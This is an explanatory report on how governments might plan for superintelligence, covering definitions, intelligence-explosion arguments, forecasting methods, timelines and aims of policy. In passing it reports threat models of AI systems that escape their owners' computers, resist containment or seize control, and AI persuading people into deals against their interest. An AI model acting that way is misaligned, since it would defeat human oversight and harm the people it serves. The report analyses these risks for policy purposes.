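# Policy planning when artificial superintelligence is a near-term possibility

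## What is the planning problem that superintelligence poses?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody is known to have built it. Forecasts of its arrival range from a few years to several decades, and some people doubt it will ever arrive. Policy planning for superintelligence means deciding what governments should do about it while people still disagree about whether it will arrive, when, and in what form. Earlier technologies posed some of the same difficulties, but not all of them.

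### What the terms cover

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable cognitive work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead sets the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and measures AI systems with the kinds of test that psychologists use on people. A system could do a great deal of paid work and still fall short. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies this standard to AI systems evaluated in publications from 2024 and 2025. Those systems did not qualify because the standard requires matching people across the whole range of abilities, and they did very well on knowledge but badly on long-term memory storage. Newer systems are far stronger, but a law that takes effect "when AGI arrives" would still start on different dates under different definitions.

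Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, regardless of its design or how it compares with a human mind. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four versions of this definition and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, because nobody has said what would make a change "comparable" to the industrial revolution. The versions also differ in scope. Holden Karnofsky's, from 2016, has no upper limit, while Horowitz's, from 2018, excludes superintelligence. Two ministries that agree to prepare for transformative AI could therefore be planning for different things.

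A government's plans depend on whether it is preparing for AGI, transformative AI or superintelligence. If it plans for AGI, it will think mostly about jobs, taxes and schooling. Planning for transformative AI means preparing for upheaval however AI causes it, even if no system is smarter than a person. For superintelligence, the main question is whether people will stay in control at all and, if so, which people. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of legal personality, asks whether law designed to discipline human conduct could constrain a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that superintelligence may follow soon after AGI, in which case a plan that ends at AGI would cover only a short period.

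Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that a presidential order directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". A US government document with "Super Intelligence" in its title may therefore be about ordinary software.

### The intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems take over research tasks, in effect enlarging the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. They focus on software because a better program can be used in research almost at once, whereas new chips and factories take years. They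 estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, one leading company's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. The returns to research effort, *r*, measures whether growth in the workforce can make up for that growing difficulty. If *r* is below 1, workforce growth cannot keep up, and progress fades. Progress keeps its pace if *r* is exactly 1 and accelerates for as long as *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI research, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise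 tenfold within about a year and a half, so that what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

Several obstacles could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and if the experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone could not set off an explosion. A single training run can last three months or more, and some research tasks may resist automation. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and the estimates of *r* rest on thin historical data and simplified models. For planners, the uncertainty is mostly about speed. They would have time to monitor developments, pass laws and amend them if superintelligence arrived over twenty years, but might have only months in an explosion.

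### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the "dilemma of control". While a technology is young, society can still change it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*), because people have built their industries and habits around the technology. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

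Leaded petrol is a good example, because officials did look for the harm early. Ethyl gasoline, petrol with a lead compound added, went on sale in the United States in 1923. Workers who handled the concentrated compound were seriously poisoned, and the makers suspended sales in May 1925. The Surgeon General's committee (1926) then had about seven months to judge whether the fuel endangered the public. Its investigators examined 252 men in Ohio and at two industrial plants. They compared drivers and garage workers who used leaded fuel with others who did not, and with factory workers exposed to lead dust. The drivers showed no sign of extra lead. The garage workers, who had typically been exposed for about two years, had absorbed a little more lead than their counterparts but had no detectable symptoms.

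The committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that proper regulations governed it. It also warned that widespread use might prove more hazardous than its small study suggested, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might cause chronic disease after longer exposure, and it asked for the research to continue. Leaded petrol was off the American market by 1986, sixty years after the committee reported, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) gives a United Nations estimate that the worldwide phase-out prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

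Physicians had known for centuries that lead was a poison. But in 1926 nobody could show what small doses would do to a whole population over decades, and the surest way to find out was to expose the population to lead in the air for that long.

### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor, defined the pacing problem in Arizona State University's *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018): "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Legislatures rarely take up any given subject, agencies must gather evidence before they make rules, and courts rule on events long after they happen.

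The American antitrust case against Microsoft shows the last of these. The federal government and a group of states sued in May 1998 over Microsoft's efforts to defeat a rival web browser, Netscape Navigator. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the appeal in June 2001 and remarked in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001) that three years was fast for a case of that size. But more than six years had passed since the earliest conduct at issue, and the court wrote that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". Orders to change the company's conduct might come too late, because innovation had already made much of that conduct obsolete. Breaking up the company would mean trying to restore competition in a market that had changed. The court upheld part of the finding against Microsoft but threw out the order to split it.

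A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, because speed helps only if the government knows what to legislate about. The US Congress acted early on home taping with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, but according to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

Both problems have already shaped AI policy. Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might one day help make biological weapons but could not tell what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Detailed rules would probably have missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures. By June 2026, Amodei judged that the risks had become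 clear enough for binding rules, but he also worried that governments' early actions were at least a year behind the technology. Anthropic has an interest in which rules bind it, but Amodei's account closely fits Collingridge's description.

### What makes this case harder

Collingridge's remedy was to choose technologies whose mistakes are cheap and quick to correct, move in small steps and keep alternatives open. Genus and Stirling list the features that Collingridge thought made a technology hard to correct, including long construction times, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI already has heavy capital costs. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are investing more capital, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined.

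Some mistakes with superintelligence might be impossible to correct. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that operate outside their owners' computers and resist containment, with human extinction as the extreme result. They also describe a state that turns a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rulers who need fewer people's cooperation because machines do the work of government. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Lock-in is an outcome, such as a regime or a set of values, that becomes practically impossible to reverse. Trial and error eventually removed lead from petrol, but it does not work against existential catastrophe or lock-in.

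*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) goes further and claims that all theories of governance assume rulers and ruled have comparable mental ability, and that core requirements of governance fail when this assumption is false. If that is right, rules written for the period after superintelligence may be worth little, and governments must do most of their useful work beforehand. The transition might still be gradual. Chan and colleagues allow that AI could surpass people in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it does so generally. Laboratory experiments and supply chains would slow even a very intelligent machine, and some balance of power could survive if the technology spread to many hands. Planners cannot count on any of this, but a single irreversible moment is not certain either.

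Policymakers have little precedent to draw on. Karnofsky defines transformative AI by comparing it to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no government planned for either. Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel in some ways, since a state could not leave them to the market. But Winter and Bullock, who draw this comparison, point out that transformative AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is so far only a possibility.

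Regulators usually know less than the firms they regulate, but they can examine a product once it is on sale. The AI systems most relevant to an intelligence explosion, however, are used first inside the companies that build them. Much of what outsiders know about this use comes from figures the companies choose to publish. Anthropic, for example, reported that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, write that existing reporting laws either cover such internal use poorly or do not specify what companies must report.

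Lead time, the time between deciding on a measure and having it work, may be the hardest constraint. Winter and Bullock observe that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers. If a safeguard takes three years, a government that waits for an unmistakable sign of danger will have it in time only if the sign comes at least three years before the danger. An intelligence explosion would shorten that interval. At ten times the present pace of progress, three years would bring thirty years' worth of advances. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, less than two years away.

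AI might shorten some lead times too. In computer security, it could speed up both attack and defence. Chan and colleagues expect AI to help less where the defence is physical. It could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

### From seminar rooms to heads of government

In the 1950s and 1960s, Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good wrote about machines that outthink people, but policy research on the subject dates largely from the 2010s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, which he wrote with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, considered the political consequences of superintelligent AI but still called it a "speculative prospect". A research field grew up around such questions, and *Advanced AI governance*,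 a review of its literature, lists a dozen competing names for the kind of AI at issue. In 2025, California and New York passed laws that require leading developers to publish their safety policies. In early October 2026, about a week after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its stated purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026).

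### Two choices

Preparing early takes money and officials' attention from other work. Rules that bind developers may delay medical and other benefits, or may fit the eventual danger as badly as the taping law fitted the computer. Governments cannot do everything at once or wait until they know when superintelligence will arrive, so they have to choose what to do first and how much to give up now to guard against a danger that may never come.

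## How far can forecasts guide policy?

A government that needs three years to build a safeguard would like to know whether it has that long. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability. In late 2026, serious timelines for AI that outdoes human professionals ranged from 2027 to 2050 and beyond. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the methods behind such dates in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it. There are four main methods.

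### Expert surveys

AI researchers answered the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2035. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves into one. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement, so two analysts can get different results from the same answers.

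In the survey's 2023 round, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. But when the organisers asked about the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. It is hard to believe both answers, because machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap partly to wording and partly to a difference in subject, since they interpret full automation as requiring employers to deploy the machines. Even when the definition stayed the same, changing the question's phrasing moved the median by ten to fifteen years.

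People who know how AI works may still be poor at predicting its progress. An analysis of 95 older predictions found no clear difference between those of experts and non-experts, and some tendency to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. Todd (2026) gives a more recent example in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In December 2024, over a thousand AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems, with a computer-checked proof.

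### Crowds and prediction markets

Forecasting platforms collect probabilities from anyone who wants to take part, reward accuracy with points or money, and combine the answers. The largest AGI question is on Metaculus, with nearly 2,000 responses. In February 2026 its forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In 2020 their median was about 2070.

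Crowd forecasts respond to news faster than annual surveys do, and Metaculus has a good record on short-term, well-specified questions. The arrival of AGI is a long-term question and hard to specify. The platform has to define AGI by a concrete test, which is usually easier to pass than the broad idea behind it, and this makes the forecast date earlier. In real-money markets, few traders want to lock up their money for a decade, and when trading is thin, a rich participant with shares in AI companies could move the price. Skill on short-term questions also may not carry over to long-term ones. In one tournament, superforecasters (generalists with excellent records on short-term questions) and specialists debated AI risk for months and still disagreed substantially.

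### Models based on computing power

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model is the best-known forecast based on compute, the processing power used to train or run AI. Cotra first estimated how much computation a human brain performs, and from that how much it would take to train a machine of similar ability. She then projected how much developers would spend, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how far better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Her median estimate for when developers could afford the required computation was around 2050. Tom Davidson extended the approach in 2023 by adding AI's own contribution to AI research.

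Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them can move the forecast by decades. Nobody has shown that matching the brain's computation would produce comparable intelligence. Cotra's largest known error, however, was underestimating algorithmic progress. In a retrospective quoted in the online discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the writer Scott Alexander found that Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of computation, but had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the actual figure was 200%. Over five years, algorithms become about 3.7 times as efficient at the lower rate and 243 times at the higher one. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about progress on a single task. Analysts who put newer data into these models get central estimates around 2030.

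### Trend extrapolation

The simplest forecasting method is to measure something repeatedly and extend the trend. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, called the system's time horizon. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had one of nearly five hours. At that pace, time horizons would reach a forty-hour working week after three more doublings, or about 21 months.

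A trend may change, or it may not lead to the outcome the forecaster expects. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list two "huge weaknesses" in their own earlier use of time horizons. One is that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough. The other is that people disagree about whether the growth in time horizons should itself speed up, and the forecast dates depend heavily on the answer.

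Tests also become less informative over time. When the general-knowledge test MMLU appeared in 2020, the best model scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86%, and later models bunched so closely in the high 80s that their scores hardly distinguished them. Some of the gain may have come from exposure to the test rather than greater knowledge. When researchers removed one of the answer options from MMLU questions, GPT-4 correctly guessed it 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen the test in training. Sarma and colleagues also note that OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, and that the contributing mathematicians did not know this.

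### Forecasts in late 2026

In November 2026 many forecasters moved their forecast dates at once, mostly because of a single report by METR, which had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic using internal data and staff interviews. Until October 2025, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on an internal index that combines many tests. Since then they have gained about 29 a year, or 1.9 times as many, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report. Under other assumptions about how difficult the test questions were, METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. It guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. METR also judged that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of the report omits the evidence for this.

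The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, responded within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if AI supplies 80% of the additional 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the old one. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this by November 2026 below 4%. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

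The 2027 date comes from extending several trends. A straight line fitted to AI's skill at choosing what to research gives July or September 2027, and the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs gives late 2027. People's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work give mid-2028. Among the model runs that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because so much of the data comes from one company. Self-reports are also unreliable. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to do their work with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools are far better now, but people may still misjudge their productivity. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion.

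Others moved in the same direction. Later in November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could seize control within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026) collects these revisions in *Quickly, There’s No Time* and adds that many sceptics remain.

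The newest broad survey came before the METR report and gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts and superforecasters about AGI. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If so, the median expert expected this in 2050, and superforecasters said 2047. Because the 2050 date is conditional on agreement before 2100, the expert's answers imply a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and even odds only some years after that.

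The institute itself has misstated a result worded this way. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier report gave 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would later judge that rapid progress had happened. The institute corrected the error.

### Why the dates differ

| Source | What has to happen | Central estimate |
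|---|---|---|
| 2023 expert survey, in Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| The same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Metaculus, February 2026, in 80,000 Hours | AI passes a four-part test | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI on sale outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all desk work, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
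| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers alone are worth more to a company than the best human ones without AI | 2027 |

The forecasts differ partly because they predict different events, listed in the middle column. Automating AI research is a narrower achievement than outperforming people at every task, which may include physical tasks. The forecasts were also made at different times. The researchers who gave 2047 did so in 2023, before most of the progress that worries forecasters now.

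Different definitions do not fully explain the gap between the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform only 90% of professionals, while Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform the very best before 2028. The institute's definition adds conditions about price, sale and the panel's agreement, but these can hardly account for a gap of more than twenty years. The two groups also disagree about what AI will be able to do. Sarma and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement among people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data.

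They trace the disagreement to three questions. One is whether developers can reach AGI by scaling up current systems or will need new ideas. Sceptics have argued that current systems cannot make the conceptual leaps that new ideas require. That claim has become harder to defend, at least in mathematics, where AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026.

It is also uncertain how fast AGI would change the economy once it exists. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. American factories took two to four decades to become measurably more productive after they began to adopt electricity. AI spreads faster, since anyone with an internet connection can use it, but reorganising a factory around it is much harder than signing up for a chatbot.

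The last is how fast AI improves once it does much of its own research. Better evidence on this would help most, but AI companies hold nearly all of it. METR's access to Anthropic was an exception.

### When the dates keep moving

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. By the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had moved his forecast to about 2030. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median for AI that can replace a company's programmers forward from late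 2029 to mid-2028, and the larger revision followed in November.

Sarma and colleagues, writing before the November revision, thought that the difference between 2027 and 2030 had "limited operational consequence", because estimates had moved so far forward since 2020. But that difference decides whether a measure that takes three years to put in place is ready in time. Suppose a ministry had accepted a forecast of 2030 in December 2025 and ordered a safeguard that would take four years. Eleven months later, the same forecaster expected an intelligence explosion in 2027, and the ministry would still have had three years of work to do. If it had started in April 2025 and cancelled when the forecast moved later, it would have had even less of the safeguard in place. Forecasters can change a date in an afternoon, so a ministry that reorganises its plans each time will not finish any of them.

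Past accuracy helps somewhat in deciding whom to believe. Todd scored forecasts against the eighteen months to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, the median expert on the spring 2026 panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

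Todd's result does not mean that the boldest prediction is usually right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent public predictions. Five had come due by September 2026, and four of those had failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is tiny and favours striking claims, so it cannot overturn Todd's result, but it is a reason to discount confident predictions that name a particular year.

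Predicting benchmark scores accurately doesn't show who is right about AGI. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The two groups mostly agreed about the scores but disagreed about what would follow from them.

### Is AGI a single threshold?

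Some researchers think the question behind all these dates is badly framed, because AI improves unevenly. A system may write code like an expert but fail at elementary reasoning about physical objects. If that continues, no single quantity rises towards AGI, and there is no agreed way to combine scores from different fields. More data may not help, since researchers lack shared standards for what counts as evidence.

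Sarma and colleagues reply that the idea of AGI still makes sense if it means performing every task at the level of a human expert. AGI then arrives when a system's weakest ability reaches that level. But they concede that uneven abilities make progress hard to judge. A system that outperforms people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields make up the other 20%.

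The reply successfully defends the definition, but the objection is still a good reason for governments to ask forecasters about specific abilities. An AI system that could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous even if it could not plan a holiday, so a health ministry needs a forecast of that ability. Likewise, an intelligence explosion requires AI that is good at AI research, even if it is bad at everything else. This is one advantage of forecasting the AI Futures Project's "superhuman AI researcher" rather than AGI.

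### What a planner can take from a forecast

Sarma and colleagues rate the commonly cited signals by how consistent and independent they are. They give the highest rating to growth in compute, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier forecast dates. They give a middle rating to scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI systems with more compute and data, because the pattern may not continue. They rate predictions of a particular year and forecasts of economic effects lowest. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting AGI, since it has not happened.

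Even the top-rated signals are not fully independent. The companies that invest most in AI also make some of the boldest claims about it, and may be spending partly because they fear falling behind a rival. Forecasters read one another's work and often know one another, as the revisions of November 2026 illustrate. When several groups revise their forecasts in the same direction after one report, their revisions add much less evidence than several independent findings would.

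Forecasts can also alter what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the growing number of components on a computer chip became an industry target and, in Moore's words, "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that AGI will arrive soon may attract money and talent and so bring AGI closer, or it may alarm governments into slowing development. Lifland and colleagues want a pause, but they assume in their forecast that there will not be one. If governments took their advice and 2027 passed without AGI, the forecast would look wrong even if it had been right about what would happen without a pause. A planner should ask which policies a forecast assumes and how the predicted date would change under different policies.

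For any particular measure, a government needs to estimate the chance that AI reaches the dangerous level before the measure is ready. If the measure takes three years to prepare, Lifland and colleagues would put that chance above half for AI that can take over AI research. The Metaculus forecasters gave AGI about a one in four chance of arriving by 2029. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave roughly a one in five chance by 2039 (25% of 80%), and so presumably a much lower chance by 2029. Averaging these figures would not produce a reliable probability, because they concern different events. But each comes from people who have thought hard about the question, and a government could treat early arrival as remote only if it relied on the lowest.

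Disagreement among forecasters is not a reason to wait. 80,000 Hours compares waiting to boarding an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. A government that puts off a three-year measure until forecasters agree is acting as if the later dates were right. But whether the measure is worthwhile also depends on what it costs, how well it would work and how much harm it might prevent, so two governments could accept the same forecast and reasonably choose differently.

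## What would superintelligence change about the aims of policy?

A forecast helps a government decide how soon to act, but not what to aim for. Governments already disagree about their aims, with some putting equality first and others growth or liberty. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's existing aims. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask which decisions a burst of AI-driven progress would force on governments, and which of those decisions need work beforehand.

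### The vector field approach

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask how the unusual circumstances that superintelligence would bring should change the weight a person now gives to an aim, such as economic equality. They do not argue for any ethical theory. Perhaps everyone should care about equality somewhat more than they do now. What the aim means might also change, because some kinds of inequality would stop mattering and others would start to. The approach is modeled on a vector field, which in mathematics attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political views, and each arrow shows which way a view should move.

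The method is useful only if the arrows form a pattern. If every ideology led to its own unrelated conclusion, f would be "nothing more than a lookup table". Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn think there are patterns, and they derive them from thirteen special circumstances, grouped under four headings. They exclude advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. For example, superintelligence might give each of two rivals more reason to attack the other, but neither would want a general rule of attacking more.

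| Head | What would be unusual | What deserves more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Very large and rapid technological gains | Reaching safe superintelligence and spreading its benefits soon |
| | A real chance that AI destroys humanity | Safety research and caution among developers |
| | Races or cheap doomsday weapons that no state can stop alone | The ability to impose drastic controls if catastrophe would otherwise follow |
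| | Change too fast for existing institutions | Order and smooth adaptation |
| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk, including people who never agreed to it | Some benefit for everyone |
| | Wealth and power may concentrate or change hands | Continuity |
| | Nobody yet knows who will win | Arrangements, made in advance, to share the gains |
| | A vast surplus | Meeting every widely accepted need that costs little |
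| Population | Digital minds that may be able to suffer | Preventing their mistreatment |
| | Digital minds can multiply very quickly | Rules about creating new ones |
| Process | Deep, unfamiliar and technical questions | Wisdom, technical understanding and reasoning from first principles |
| | Events that outrun normal procedures | Fast decisions, or the power to slow AI down |
| | Norms such as consent may stop working | Willingness to revise them |

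The argument for universal benefit rests on fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still bear her share of the risk, so she should get a share of the gains. Rules about creating digital minds matter because unlimited copying could undermine institutions such as child support and voting. A state can promise to support every child only because people have few children, but digital parents could make any number of copies. If digital minds could vote, a candidate's supporters could copy themselves until they won. A democracy would have to deny equal votes to some persons, restrict copying, or let people with money buy votes by paying for copies.

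Consent is one norm that might fail. Law and morality allow many things between people who agree to them. If an AI system could persuade almost anyone to accept almost any deal, agreement would no longer show that the deal was good for the person who accepted it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser.

### How a large surplus changes the case for sharing

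A basic income of $40,000 a year for all 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would cost about $300 trillion a year. For 5% of world output to cover that, total output would have to be about $6 quadrillion. The world produced $81 trillion in 2017, or $128 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries, so output would have to grow 50 to 75 times, which takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and six doublings at that pace would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that once machines match human intelligence, the economy might double every year or even every month.

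Suppose one voter favours a basic income and another opposes it because it would need high taxes and discourage work. In 2017 this income would have cost two to four times everything the world produced, so the opponent would have been right to reject it. If it cost 5% of output and machines did nearly all the work, both objections would be much weaker. The voters might still disagree about the amount, but both would have more reason to support a basic income than before.

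Someone who gives no weight to other people's welfare would share nothing with them, however rich the world became. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn therefore think that in a very rich world the priority is to ensure that no one's share is zero, and they call the minimal generosity this requires "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. If 0.1% of one state's output could give everyone on Earth an excellent life, whether that state gave 0.1% or nothing would matter far more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%. Campaigners for foreign aid now try to raise the amount that countries give, but with a vast surplus in prospect they should focus more on securing a guaranteed minimum.

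The example shows that sharing would cost little, but a government or company that controlled the surplus might still refuse to share it. The argument therefore best supports making binding commitments before anyone has the surplus.

These directions do not determine a single ideal policy, so people with different values could endorse every row of the table and still oppose each other's policies. People start from different positions, and the method does not specify how far each should move. The directions also conflict. An old person who hopes that superintelligent medicine will arrive in time may accept more danger than someone who gives great weight to future generations. Drastic controls might require one state to hold decisive power over the others, which is the concentration that continuity is meant to prevent. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn do not specify how to weigh such aims against each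 other, and they leave concrete proposals to later work because governments, companies and research funders have different powers and constraints.

### A century of progress in a decade

The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. They estimate that in early 2025, AI systems were becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year at a given level of ability, while the computing power available to run them grew about 2.5 times a year. Together these trends would multiply the number of AI systems of a given ability by 25 each year. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does little of the research. But once AI contributes as much as all human researchers combined, total research effort grows at close to AI's rate.

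Twice the effort does not bring twice the progress. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and people who work at the same time often duplicate one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology reached, and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 to allow for duplicated work and β at 2.4 to allow for discoveries becoming harder. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year. To make it improve ten times as fast for a decade, effort would have to jump about 21-fold at once and then grow by 40% a year, a roughly 600-fold increase in total.

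Even their conservative scenario goes far beyond that. It assumes that training runs stop growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Better algorithms and more chips still multiply AI research effort fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold in a decade. Under the formula, this equals more than 300 years of progress at the present rate. The argument therefore does not depend on the self-reinforcing loop of an intelligence explosion, although such a loop would make progress even faster.

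Research also needs laboratories, equipment and drug trials, which would not multiply ten-millionfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase in effort from about 1,000-fold (rounded up) to 10,000-fold. They argue that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. But the allowance is an assumption, and the result also depends on the formula relating research effort to progress. In a footnote, they try a formula in which additional researchers run out of useful parallel work much sooner. The same ten-millionfold increase then speeds up progress only about thirteenfold, even before they allow for discoveries becoming harder, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear". Nobody has data on research effort growing this much, so a century of progress in a decade is a serious possibility but not a firm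 prediction.

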